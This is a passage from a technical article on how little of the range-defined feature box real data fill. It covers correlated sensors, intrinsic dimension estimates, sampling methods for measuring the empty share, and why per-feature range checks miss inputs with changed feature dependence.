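Checking features two at a time can help distinguish the two kinds of gap. Thirty features make 435 pairs, and halving both ranges gives each pair four quadrants. If the parameters are independent and uniform, each quadrant should contain about 250,000 of the million runs, so an empty quadrant is strong evidence of dependence. The check can miss dependence that involves three or more features. Suppose a third feature is in its upper half whenever the first two are both in their upper halves or both in their lower halves, and in its lower half otherwise.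 Every pair of these features can then fill all four quadrants, even though four of the eight three-way cells must stay empty.

Whether an unsampled gap does harm depends on the function being learned. If the function changes slowly enough, the nearest training point gives a safe estimate, but in 30 dimensions that point is usually far away. For at least 97% of new runs, the nearest of a million earlier runs is more than 0.8 times a parameter's full range away. The function would have to change little over that distance, which is a much stronger condition than having no sudden jumps.

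An additive function can change a great deal and still be predictable in the gaps. It is a sum of separate functions of the features, $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$. With two features, three corners of a rectangle determine the fourth:

$$f(a', b') = f(a', b) + f(a, b') - f(a, b).$$

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, used this property to generate images. Their decoders turn the positions of two balls into a picture by adding one image per ball. The training pictures showed each ball high separately but never both at once. An additive decoder could still draw that combination, while a non-additive decoder failed. The result also covers functions that become additive after a known one-to-one transformation, such as taking the logarithm of a product.

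The three-corner argument needs data at three corners, and strongly correlated features may not provide them. If thermometers A and B always agree, the data show only the sum $f_A(t) + f_B(t)$ at each temperature $t$. Adding any function to $f_A$ and subtracting it from $f_B$ leaves the fit unchanged but changes the prediction wherever the thermometers differ. In *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, Dong and Ma (2023) prove that additive models can extrapolate to new combinations when each feature's own distribution stays about the same. Their theorem requires a well-conditioned covariance matrix, meaning that no direction has far less variance than another. For the pair at a correlation of 0.9, the variances along the ellipse's two axes differ by a factor of 19. For twenty thermometers in the tank, the largest and smallest variances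 differ by a factor of 181.

Many useful functions aren't additive. A fault alarm based on $(x_A - x_B)^2$ depends on both readings together, and its output stays near zero throughout a log in which the thermometers agree. Dong and Ma note that even two-layer neural networks have no guarantee outside the region the training distribution covers without further assumptions about how the new data differ.

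### Estimating the filled share of images

We can estimate the filled share for digital images, even in thousands of dimensions, because compression gives a rough count of typical images. An 8-bit image is a list of $N$ whole numbers from 0 to 255, with three per pixel if the image is in colour. If every value covers that full range in training, the box contains $2^{8N}$ possible images.

Now take a lossless code that needs about $b$ bits per value for nearly every image in the collection. If no codeword is the beginning of another, at most $2^{L}$ images can have codewords of $L$ bits or fewer. Nearly all the probability therefore sits on at most about $2^{bN}$ images, and the filled share is at most about

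$$2^{bN} / 2^{8N} = 2^{-(8-b)N}.$$

Shen, Gan and Ling (2025), in *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start*, built such a code from a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from images. It averaged 2.57 bits per value on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. With $N = 3{,}072$, typical photographs therefore fill at most about $10^{-5{,}000}$ of the box. FLIF, an older format in their comparison, averaged 4.14 bits, which would give a limit of about $10^{-3{,}600}$. No lossless code can average fewer bits than the entropy, so a better code can only lower this limit. Most of the loss probably comes from total correlation, because single pixel values are spread over much of their range while neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

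Researchers usually report a model's score rather than the length of an actual code. *Image Generation Models* (2026) defines this score, in bits per dimension, as the negative log-likelihood of an image divided by $N \ln 2$. The score approximates the code length the model could achieve. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, Shen and colleagues report 3.01 bits at 32 by 32 pixels and 2.59 at 128 by 128. Neighbouring pixels in the larger images are closer together in the scene, which probably makes them easier to predict, as with thermometers placed closer together along a pipe. A 128 by 128 image has 49,152 values, and the estimate falls to about $10^{-80{,}000}$.

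## What if the data lie near a curve or surface?

Many machines have more sensors than factors driving the readings. In a pump, for example, the load largely sets the motor current, bearing temperature, vibration and outlet pressure. If the load alone determined these readings, they would trace a curve through feature space as it rose from idle to full. A second factor, such as room temperature, would spread them over a surface. The intrinsic dimension, $k$, is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the curve or surface, which is 1 for a curve and 2 for an ordinary surface.

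Wind turbines are a similar case. Their monitoring systems continuously record measurements such as wind speed, gear oil temperature, lubricant pressure, output power and rotor speed, according to *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring* (2025). These readings can't vary independently, because the wind turns the rotor, the rotor drives the generator and the moving gears heat the oil.

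### From a surface to a tube

A curve has no area, and a $k$-dimensional surface has no volume in a space with more than $k$ dimensions. If the data lay exactly on such a surface, the box would be completely empty. Real readings are noisy, so we take the supported region to be every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the surface. This region is a tube, and *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that it has the same dimension as the whole space, even though the surface inside it does not. With $d$ features, its volume is about

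$$M \cdot \omega_{d-k} \cdot \varepsilon^{d-k},$$

where $M$ is the length of the curve or the area of the surface (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), and $\omega_m$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $m$ dimensions. A garden hose is the familiar case. Its volume is its length times $\pi\varepsilon^2$, because every cross-section is a disc. In general the cross-section is a ball in the $d-k$ directions perpendicular to the surface.

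The formula requires that the tube doesn't overlap itself, so the radius $\varepsilon$ must be smaller than the radius of the tightest bend and less than half the gap between stretches of the surface that pass near each other. The ends or edges must also make up only a small part of the tube. Curved surfaces need further corrections, which Hermann Weyl worked out in 1939, but these are small for a thin tube. For a sphere in three dimensions, with $\varepsilon$ a tenth of its radius, the correction is 0.3%.

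### One cause, many sensors

Suppose the load sets every sensor on the pump, and we scale each reading to rise steadily from 0 at idle to 1 at full load. The data then follow the main diagonal of the box, which has length $\sqrt d$. The box has a volume of 1, so with $\varepsilon = 0.05$,

$$\text{filled share} \approx \sqrt{d}\;\omega_{d-1}\,(0.05)^{d-1}.$$

| Sensors | Filled share |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 |
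| 3 | 0.014 |
| 5 | $7 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| 10 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 20 | $4 \times 10^{-26}$ |

These figures are slightly too high because the tube sticks out of the box near the two corners, but this affects less than a tenth of its length.

Every sensor after the first is redundant and multiplies the filled share by roughly $\varepsilon$. The exact factor is 0.077 for the fourth sensor, 0.043 for the tenth and 0.029 for the twentieth. It keeps falling because a ball of fixed radius has less and less volume in high dimensions.

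A fixed radius becomes too small, however, if each sensor adds its own independent noise. With a standard deviation of $\sigma$ per sensor, a typical reading is about $\sigma\sqrt{d-1}$ from the line, so the tube has to widen as sensors are added. The fraction of the box it fills then declines exponentially, with each added sensor eventually multiplying it by a steady factor of $4.13\sigma$, the effective width of the noise. For $\sigma = 0.02$, that factor is 0.083, and with ten sensors the tube fills about $6 \times 10^{-10}$ of the box.

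If the sensors don't respond in proportion to the load, the curve may bend. But as long as each reading only rises or only falls as the load increases, the curve's length stays between $\sqrt d$ and $d$, because each sensor can add at most 1 to it. For ten sensors, bending can therefore raise the filled share by a factor of at most 3.2. To fill the ten-dimensional box, the curve would have to be about 155 billion times as long as one side of the box.

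Adding a second cause has a larger effect. If five of the ten sensors follow the load and the other five follow the room temperature, the data lie near a flat surface of area 5. The exponent drops from 9 to 8, and the filled share of the box rises about 40-fold to $8 \times 10^{-10}$.

At the other extreme, the features may satisfy only one constraint. *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics* (2026) includes a robot arm with seven joints whose hand must keep one position coordinate fixed. The seven joint angles then lie on a six-dimensional surface. This surface has no volume, but a little noise thickens it into a tube with substantial volume, since that volume contains only one factor of $\varepsilon$.

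### Curves that correlation misses

When the data follow a straight diagonal, the correlations are close to 1 and $\det R$ is close to 0, so the ellipsoid formula also gives a nearly empty box. If the data follow a curve that bends back on itself, the formula can be badly wrong.

Some sensors report the angle of a rotating shaft as two signals, its cosine and its sine. The readings lie on a circle, so over many turns the two signals have zero correlation, and an ellipse touching the sides of the box would fill 79% of it. But if noise moves the readings up to 0.1 off a circle of radius 1, they occupy a ring that covers only 26% of its box. The two signals are never both near zero, although the range check would accept such a reading.

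A delay can have a similar effect. Suppose the load on a machine rises and falls once a day, and the temperature of its heavy casing follows about five hours behind. The same load then occurs at one temperature while the casing is warming and another while it is cooling, so the readings trace a hysteresis loop. If both signals are sine waves, their correlation is the cosine of the delay expressed as an angle. Five hours of a 24-hour cycle is 75 degrees, which gives a correlation of about 0.26. A six-hour delay would give zero.

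The mismatch can be much larger with more features. Forecasting models often represent the time of day by the cosine and sine of $\theta, 2\theta, 3\theta$ and so on, where the angle $\theta$ turns once every 24 hours. Five such pairs make ten features that all depend only on the time of day. Over whole days no two of them are correlated, so $\det R$ is exactly 1 and the touching ellipsoid would fill 0.0025 of the box. But the features trace a closed curve about 23 times as long as a side of the box. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.05 of a side, the tube fills at most $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the box, even though the curve's convex hull is a solid ten-dimensional region. A correlation matrix with only zeros off the diagonal therefore doesn't show that the box is full.

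Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the straight directions in which data vary most, has the same weakness. It would find ten equally important directions in the time-of-day features. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, describe a $k$-dimensional closed surface in $2k$ features that doesn't fit in any flat space of fewer than $2k$ dimensions. Similarly, in the materials science paper *Surprisingly High Redundancy in Electronic Structure Data Across Materials* (2025), PCA gave no significant reduction in dimension, while methods based on the distances between neighbouring points found a much lower dimension.

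### How to estimate the intrinsic dimension

One widely used method of this kind is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. It works as follows:

1. For each data point, find the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.
2. Compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$ for every point.
3. Sort the ratios, and for each value $u$ find the share $F(u)$ of ratios that are no larger.
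4. Plot $-\ln(1 - F(u))$ against $\ln u$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $k$.

The method assumes that the density is about constant around each point and its two neighbours. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in that ball. The ratio exceeds $u$ only if the nearest neighbour is inside a smaller ball, with a radius $u$ times shorter, which has a share $u^{-k}$ of the volume. Hence

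$$P(\mu > u) = u^{-k},$$

and taking logarithms gives the straight line in step 4. Half the ratios exceed 2 for a curve, 1.41 for a surface and 1.035 for a 20-dimensional surface. The ratios get closer to 1 as the dimension rises, which makes high dimensions hard to tell apart.

### What researchers have found in real data

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a related method to image collections. They estimated that ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 values each, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43, depending on how many neighbours they used. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, the estimates ran from 13 to 26.

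The method was tested on artificial pictures of dogs from an image generator. Its estimates came out near ten when only ten of the generator's input numbers varied, but stayed below 32 when all 128 did. The pictures may have had fewer than 128 dimensions, but the result suggests that the true figure for ImageNet could be well above 43.

More recent work gives similar numbers. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) used TwoNN on images of one kind at a time and found about 20 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class such as cats, and about 45 for larger photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. They then adjusted random noise until a standard classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed a given class. The set of images made this way had at least 500 dimensions, so a classifier can be confident about a vast range of inputs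 that look nothing like its training photographs.

There is a theoretical reason to expect robot data to lie near a low-dimensional surface. In *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025) studied simulated robots that learn to move by trial and error. The features are measurements such as joint angles and velocities, and the robot acts by applying a torque at each joint. They proved that, under certain conditions, the states a robot reaches over a short time lie near a surface of at most $2a + 1$ dimensions, where $a$ is the number of torques. For a simulated cheetah with six torques, the limit is 13. TwoNN estimates of the dimension for four robots were all below the corresponding limits.

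They also tested a simple system with one control and three to ten features. The states their neural-network controllers reached had an estimated dimension of no more than 3, although a controller that changed its behaviour over time could have driven the system to any state. In this case, most of the box was empty because of how the controllers behaved.

Ordinary tables can also have low intrinsic dimension. *Less Noise, More Signal* (2025) reports that software-engineering data sets with dozens to hundreds of columns often reduce to about six dimensions or fewer.

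Researchers have also estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations, the numbers a neural network computes inside its layers. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found dimensions mostly between 5 and 38 in layers with 768 to 4,096 activations. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) studied six models with layers 768 to 2,048 activations wide, and each model's highest layer estimate was about 19 to 22.

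The evidence from activations is weaker than it looks. Estimates of intrinsic dimension typically rise through the early layers of a network and fall later. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension can't rise like this, because almost every type of layer can stretch distances by only a limited factor, and such a map never increases dimension. They also point out that a language model's inputs are sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so they give at most a countable set of separate points, which has dimension zero. They suggest that the estimates instead reflect how evenly the activations vary across directions.

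### Scale, noise and sample size

The apparent dimension of a data set can depend on the scale at which it is viewed. From far enough away, any data set looks like a single point. Closer up it may look like a curve, and closer still noise spreads it in every direction. TwoNN has no scale setting because the distance between neighbours determines the scale.

*Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports that TwoNN estimated a dimension of 18.7 instead of 1 for 500 noisy points around a circle in 32 dimensions. On a circle of radius 1, neighbouring points would be about 0.013 apart without noise, but noise of 0.05 in each feature typically separates two points by 0.4. The distances between neighbours therefore reflected mostly the noise and contained almost no information about the circle. More data would have made this worse by bringing the points closer together along the circle.

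One remedy is to repeat the estimate at several scales, for example by using smaller samples or more distant neighbours, and look for a range of scales over which it stays constant. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes several ways to look for such a range, though one may not exist.

Too little data usually makes the estimated dimension too low. In *Derivation of the Sample-Size Scaling of TWO-NN Intrinsic-Dimension Estimates from Molecular Dynamics*, Capelli (2026) simulated a small molecule and described its shape by the 45 distances between ten of its atoms. Geometry fixes the true dimension at 24. TwoNN gave 7.6 with 100 snapshots and only 15.6 with 200,000. Capelli worked out how the estimate should change with sample size and used this to extrapolate to between 23.5 and 25.3. The amount of data needed for a direct estimate grows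 exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, according to *HomID* (2025).

The estimated dimension also depends on the method. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux compared methods on 698 pictures of a sculpted face. The pictures differed only in camera position (two coordinates) and lighting (one), so the expected dimension is 3. TwoNN gave 3.5, while a method based on PCA gave 25.7.

These errors have little effect on the conclusion for photographs. The tube formula depends on $d-k$, which hardly changes whether $k$ is 43 or 400 when there are 150,528 features. The errors matter much more for the molecule, where $d-k$ is 21 but the estimate from 100 snapshots would make it about 37. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the same $M$, that error would make the filled share about $10^{26}$ times too small. Even with the right $k$, the filled share is sensitive to the noise. For ten sensors that follow one load,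 doubling $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by about 500.

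## How is the empty share measured in real data, and what has been found?

The direct way to measure the empty share is to draw points uniformly from the box and count how many land in the supported region. For the two thermometers with a correlation of 0.9, the supported region can be defined as the ellipse that holds 99% of normal readings. A program picks a temperature between 45 and 75 °C independently for each thermometer and checks whether the pair lies in the ellipse. Out of 10,000 pairs, about 3,500 would, giving a filled share of 35% with a standard error of half a percentage point.

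Any rule for the supported region works if a program can apply it to a single point. The domain checks in Adamczyk and Staniszewski's chemistry library all have the same "fit" and "predict" functions, so a chemist could fit the nearest-neighbour check to the training molecules and run it on random points from the box with a few lines of code.

### When every draw misses

The method breaks down when the filled share is tiny. If the share is $p$, the chance that $N$ draws all miss is $(1-p)^N$. This chance falls to 5% when

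$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N},$$

so zero hits in $N$ draws shows only, with 95% confidence, that the filled share is below about $3/N$. It takes 30 million draws to show that a share is no larger than $10^{-7}$. Measuring such a share to within about 10% takes 100 hits, and so a billion draws.

For ten thermometers in the well-stirred tank, the 99% ellipsoid fills at most $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$ of the box, so a million draws would give up to 27 hits. For twenty thermometers, a million draws would almost certainly give none. Zero hits would give an upper limit of $3 \times 10^{-6}$ on the share of the box that the ellipsoid fills, which would be correct but at least 57,000 times the actual share.

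The same reasoning also applies when nearly every draw is a hit. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) uses a 1942 result by Wilks to guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that at least a given fraction of a region's volume has some property.

One way to measure a very small share is to write it as a product of larger ones. The method starts with an ellipsoid big enough to contain the whole box and shrinks it in stages, so that each region holds about a tenth of the previous one's volume. A share of $10^{-7}$ then becomes a product of seven factors of about 0.1. With 10,000 independent draws per stage, or 70,000 in all, the error is about 8%, whereas direct sampling would need 1.6 billion draws for the same accuracy. Drawing uniformly from the smaller regions is hard and usually takes a random walk, whose successive points are not independent.

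If the supported region is a union of balls around the training points, there is an easier way to estimate its volume inside the box. We pick a training point at random, then draw a point uniformly from its ball. The draw scores zero if the point is outside the box, and otherwise $1/m$, where $m$ is the number of balls that contain the point. We divide by $m$ because a point in $m$ balls is $m$ times as likely to be drawn. The average score, multiplied by the number of balls and the volume of one ball, estimates the supported volume. In the five-reading table for thermometers A and B, balls of radius 5 °C have a total area of 393 square degrees and don't overlap. About 30% of draws fall outside the box, because two of the readings sit at its corners. That leaves 275 of the box's 3,540 square degrees supported, or 7.8%.

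Two papers from 2026 treat the emptiness of the box as a reason not to sample from it. *A Statistical Approach to Estimating Sample Size of Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies data on abalone, concrete and liver disorders, with five to eight features each. It rejects a uniform grid because the data are too sparse, and samples from a mixture of bell curves fitted to the data instead. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) estimates how much space lies near the boundary between a classifier's categories. Over the whole box, this measurement includes parts of the boundary that are irrelevant to the task, so the paper proposes also measuring the space near the boundary in a region close to the training data.

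### Shuffling the columns

A different test checks whether the features depend on one another. Shuffling each column separately in a copy of the training table keeps every marginal distribution but destroys every relation between features. A classifier is then trained to tell real rows from shuffled ones and tested on rows it has not seen. If the features are independent, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy in the long run. A clearly higher score shows that some combinations occur more often, and others less often, than they would if the features were independent.

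The classifier's output can also give an estimate of total correlation. With equal numbers of real and shuffled rows, the ideal classifier gives a row $x$ the odds

$$\frac{f(x)}{f_1(x_1)\,f_2(x_2)\cdots f_d(x_d)}$$

of being real, where $f$ is the joint density and the $f_j$ are the densities of the separate features. The average logarithm of these odds over real rows is exactly the total correlation. In practice this estimate fails when dependence is strong, because almost no shuffled row then resembles a real one. With 10,000 shuffled rows, there is little basis for an estimate much above $\ln 10{,}000$, or 9.2. The twenty thermometers in the tank have a total correlation of about 20.

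The shuffle test detects dependence but does not measure volume. For twenty independent waiting times, the classifier would score 50% even though the data fill only about $7 \times 10^{-12}$ of their box. The classifier can also beat 50% when the data fill nearly the whole box. Suppose two features are each uniform over their ranges, and 60% of the time they are either both in their upper halves or both in their lower halves. The best classifier would be right 55% of the time, which a few thousand rows are enough to detect, yet the smallest set holding 99% of the data fills almost 99% of the box.

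Counting how many shuffled rows land in the supported region doesn't give the filled share either. For the two thermometers, about 65% of shuffled pairs land in the 99% ellipse, compared with 35% of uniform draws, because shuffled readings still cluster around 60 °C while uniform draws are spread evenly across the box.

### Flights, restaurants and basketball players

The closest work to a direct measurement on ordinary tables comes from database research. In *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021) rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1, so the box became a unit cube. They called a point covered if at least $k$ records lay within a distance $\rho$ of it, usually with $k = 30$. Then they drew points uniformly from the cube and checked whether each was covered.

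For nearly half a million records of US flights in the last months of 2017, they found that more than 98% of the box was uncovered with three features and $\rho = 0.1$. Yet all 200 randomly chosen test points were covered. They explain that almost all the records lie close together near one corner, because features such as departure delay are nearly always close to zero. Changing $k$ or $\rho$ made little difference.

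The flight box is probably empty mainly because a few very long delays stretch the ranges (shape loss), rather than because the features are correlated. If so, shuffling the columns would leave most rows in the same crowded corner, and the classifier might have little to distinguish shuffled rows from real ones.

The same rule gives a very different result for the latitude and longitude of inspected food establishments in Chicago. The covered share rose to about 70% as the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records. It rose because the city limits fix both ranges, while the number of neighbours near each point keeps growing. Some of the box will always be empty because it covers part of Lake Michigan.

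For basketball statistics, the researchers varied the number of features from three to eight, with 20,000 records and $\rho = 0.15$. The covered share fell quickly as features were added, but part of that fall comes from the rule. If the records were spread evenly through the box, a ball of radius $\rho$ in the middle would hold about 283 of them with three features, 8 with five and 0.02 with eight. At eight features, even an evenly filled box would count as uncovered, because no ball could be expected to hold 30 records. With five features, raising $\rho$ from 0.05 to 0.25 increased the covered share from under 10% to around 40%.

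Asudeh and colleagues suggest a remedy, which is to choose the radius so that a ball would hold somewhat more than $k$ records if the data were uniform:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}} \left(\frac{c\,k\,\Gamma(d/2+1)}{n}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of records and $c$ is a small constant such as 2. For the basketball data this gives a radius of 0.09 with three features and 0.41 with eight. The eight-feature ball is nearly as wide as the box, so a record inside it may not be much like the point at its centre.

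They also tested whether lack of coverage affects predictions. They removed the records for one patch of a road map of northern Denmark and trained models to predict altitude from position. The mean squared error was close to zero overall but 714.8 in the patch. Restoring the missing records raised the patch's covered share from 2% to 92% and cut the error there to 29. They chose a patch where altitude varies a lot, and they note that a model can do well in an uncovered region if nothing unexpected happens there.

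### Comparing with independent features

The rule itself can make a box look empty, so a measured share is more informative when compared with a baseline. Ecologists have a good design for this comparison. They treat plant traits such as height, seed mass and leaf nitrogen as features, and ask how much of the space of possible trait combinations real species occupy.

*Leaf metabolic traits reveal hidden dimensions of plant form and function* measures the volume of the convex hull around real species, using five metabolic traits or eight classical ones. It compares this volume with those of hulls around species simulated in four ways, each repeated 999 times. In the first, traits are independent and uniform. In the second, they are independent but keep their observed distributions, as in the shuffle test. The last two use normal distributions, with traits independent in one and varying together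 in the other.

The first two simulations can separate the two kinds of loss. The hull is smaller with the observed distributions than with uniform traits because of the shape of each distribution. Any difference in volume between the hull simulated from the observed distributions and the hull of the real species arises only because the traits depend on one another. The simulated data should contain as many species as the real data, since a hull tends to grow as points are added.

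In *The global spectrum of plant form and function*, Díaz and colleagues found that plants worldwide occupy a highly restricted part of the space defined by six major traits, and that two dimensions capture the pattern.

### Small data sets

A small data set leaves much of the box unsampled, regardless of how the features are correlated. Suppose a chemist has 300 training compounds and five features. Dividing each feature's range into four equal parts gives 1,024 cells, and the compounds can occupy at most 29% of them. Zhang, Estro and colleagues (2025) give a similar example from engineering in *Into the Void*. With four settings at 50 levels each, 10,000 tested configurations cover 0.16% of the 6.25 million possible ones.

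Counting occupied cells doesn't show whether an empty cell is an impossible combination or just an unsampled one, but repeating the count after shuffling each feature's values separately across compounds would help. If the 300 real compounds occupied 60 cells and the shuffled ones occupied 200, dependence between features would account for much of the difference.

### Features inside a neural network

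An image classifier turns each picture into a list of features in its second-to-last layer. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning*, used the emptiness of the box around these features to train a detector for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs unlike those from the training distribution.

For each batch of training images, they found the minimum and maximum of every feature and drew points uniformly from the resulting box. They gave each point a random class label and trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell these artificial points from real features. They reasoned that most points drawn from the box are unlike real data because real features are concentrated in narrow regions. Plots from networks with only two or three features in that layer showed such regions. An artificial point can still land near real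 data by chance, so they gave the artificial points less weight.

The researchers tested the detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs from another collection, TinyImageNet, as the out-of-distribution inputs. They set each detector to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images and measured how many TinyImageNet photographs it wrongly accepted.

| Detector | TinyImageNet images wrongly accepted |
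|---|---|
| The classifier's own confidence | 41.1% |
| Discriminator without points from the box | 17.9% |
| With points from the box | 8.1% |
| With points from the box and mismatched labels | 5.0% |

The last row adds real features paired with the wrong class label. The points from the box seem to help a lot, but the term that adds them to training also rewards the discriminator for recognizing real features, so the points may not account for all of the improvement.

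They also compared uniform draws with points from the low-density parts of bell curves fitted to the features. They scored each version by how often it ranked a CIFAR-10 image above a TinyImageNet one. With two features, uniform draws did better, at 96.5% against 94.3%, but with 1,024 features the gap was 0.3 points.

This is indirect evidence about the empty share, because artificial points can be useful however empty the box is. Pei and colleagues call the uniform draws "trivial" examples. In a box with hundreds of dimensions, a uniform draw is likely to be very far from any real feature, so it reveals little about where the real data end. The full method therefore adds harder examples by generating realistic features and pushing them towards the edge of the data.

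### Mapping the empty regions

A single percentage doesn't show which combinations are missing. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2021), in *Density-based interpretable hypercube region partitioning for mixed numeric and categorical data*, divide the box into smaller boxes, each either empty or holding data of roughly similar density. Their method first scores every row by how isolated it is, using a measure such as the distance to its $m$-th nearest neighbour. A regression tree then splits the box one feature at a time, so that rows with similar scores end up together. After each split, the program cuts away empty margins wider than a set limit, such as 10% of a feature's range. Without this limit, it would report every small gap between neighbouring points.

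The volumes of the smaller boxes add up to 1, so the empty share is the total volume of the empty ones. In a worked example with 50 wines and two chemical measurements, the program found three empty boxes that together make up 24% of the whole box. By comparison, 44% of the box lies outside the convex hull of the same 50 wines. The tree finds less empty space because it removes only rectangles, while much of the space outside the hull lies in slanted corners. The current version also doesn't search for holes in the middle of a region, although it can find a gap that one of its splits happens to cross.

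The researchers propose a summary of how unevenly the data fill the box. If region $k$ holds a fraction $\phi_k$ of the rows and $V_k$ of the volume, they compute

$$\sum_k \frac{(\phi_k - V_k)^2}{V_k}.$$

An empty region adds its own volume to the sum. For the wines, the sum is 0.60, and empty regions account for 0.24 of it. The researchers treat this sum as a chi-squared statistic, but it would first have to be multiplied by the number of rows. Even then, the test would overstate the evidence, because the regions come from a tree fitted to the same data.

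Ackerman and colleagues also show how much a single outlier can raise the empty share. If incomes in a data set run from zero to \$200,000, adding one person who earns \$1,000,000 makes the income range five times as long, and the empty region this adds takes up about 80% of the new box's volume. They suggest leaving out the most isolated 1% of rows before drawing the box.

Asudeh and colleagues label points drawn from the box as covered or uncovered, then train a decision tree on the labels. Each branch ends in a set of ranges that a person can read as a description of a gap. A simple grid did much worse at finding gaps. On 900 records with three features, it wrongly marked more than 58% of uncovered test points as covered.

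Exact geometric methods require too much computation when there are many features. The Delaunay triangulation, for example, maps all the gaps in the data by connecting neighbouring points into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. For $N$ points with $d$ features, the number of steps can grow as $N^{\lceil d/2 \rceil}$. With 10,000 points, that is about $10^8$ steps for three features and $10^{20}$ for ten.

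Zhang and colleagues instead start many searchers at random positions in the space. Each searcher moves according to a formula modelled on the forces between molecules, away from data points that are very close and towards those further off. The searchers tend to settle in the middle of gaps. Each step uses only a searcher's nearest neighbours, so thousands of searchers can run in parallel.

This method finds the centres of gaps but does not measure their volume. The researchers built it to look for promising untried configurations, and in one case used it to choose the sizes and speeds of storage devices.

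## Which new inputs land in the empty part, and does the check catch any?

Few new inputs may land in the empty part even when it makes up most of the box. The 99% ellipsoid for the twenty thermometers in the tank fills almost none of the box, but as long as the tank works as it did in training, 99% of new readings fall inside that ellipsoid and nearly all the others fall just outside it. The ellipsoid's boundary is at a squared Mahalanobis distance $D^2$ of 37.6, and fewer than one reading in ten million has a $D^2$ twice as large. Points drawn uniformly from the box have an average $D^2$ of about 570.

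The empty part therefore does little harm while inputs keep coming from the training distribution. It matters when something changes which combinations occur.

### Scrambled readings pass the check

Suppose we scramble the readings of ten thermometers in the tank, as in the shuffle test, by taking each reading from a different, randomly chosen moment. A range check almost never flags such an input.

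Suppose the training set has $n$ rows, drawn independently from one distribution, with $d$ continuous features. Take a new input, independent of those rows, in which every feature keeps its training marginal. Its features can be related to one another in any way. Then

$$P(\text{the check flags the input}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}.$$

For a single feature, the new value and the $n$ training values are $n+1$ independent draws from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest. The new value is the largest with probability $1/(n+1)$ and the smallest with the same probability. It falls outside the training range only in these two cases, so the total probability is $2/(n+1)$. The check flags the input if at least one feature is out of range. By the union bound, the probability of that is at most the sum of the $d$ separate probabilities, whether or not the features are related.

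With ten features and 10,000 training rows, the range check would reject at most 0.2% of inputs, whether ordinary or scrambled. An ellipsoid that accepts 99% of ordinary readings from the ten thermometers would reject about 98.6% of scrambled ones.

The two flag rates can differ slightly. If the features rise and fall together, a single unusual input can have all ten out of range, and the flag rate for ordinary inputs can be as low as 0.02%. Scrambling can then raise the rate up to tenfold, but an operator would need thousands of inputs to notice. In practice, the check cannot detect a change that affects only the dependence between features.

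The bound still holds if the sensors round their readings, because ties only make a new extreme less likely. It can fail if the training rows aren't independent. For example, 10,000 readings taken one second apart cover less than three hours, so a reading from the next season could easily be out of range. The bound is an average over possible training sets, and about one set in twenty leaves more than 0.047% of a given feature's distribution outside its range, compared with an average of 0.02%.

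Tests that compare each feature's whole distribution separately have the same weakness. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) calls such tests "strictly blind" to changes in correlation structure. *When Marginals Match but Structure Fails* (2026) proves that identical marginals put no limit on how far the covariances can differ.

It is less clear how often a real change leaves every marginal unchanged. Rolke (2025) argues in *Power Studies For Two-sample Methods For Multivariate Data* that such changes have to follow a rather specific pattern, and expects most real differences to show up in at least one marginal. But a range check can miss these differences too, because it uses only each feature's minimum and maximum. If a thermometer starts to read 5 °C (one standard deviation) too high, only about 0.3% of its readings will fall outside a range set by 10,000 training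 rows.

### Ordinary inputs that fail the check

With many features, the check has the opposite fault. If the features are independent, an ordinary input passes with probability

$$\left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d \approx e^{-2d/n}.$$

With 1,000 features and 10,000 rows, about 18% of ordinary inputs have at least one feature out of range. Bringing that down to 1% would take about 200,000 rows. The range check therefore rejects many ordinary inputs, while still accepting unusual combinations of values that are each in range.

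Widening the box reduces false alarms but makes the check miss more inputs that land in the empty part. For 1,000 independent, bell-shaped features, the default 5% margin in the recipes package would cut false alarms from 18% to about 4%, but it would also make the box more than $10^{41}$ times as large.

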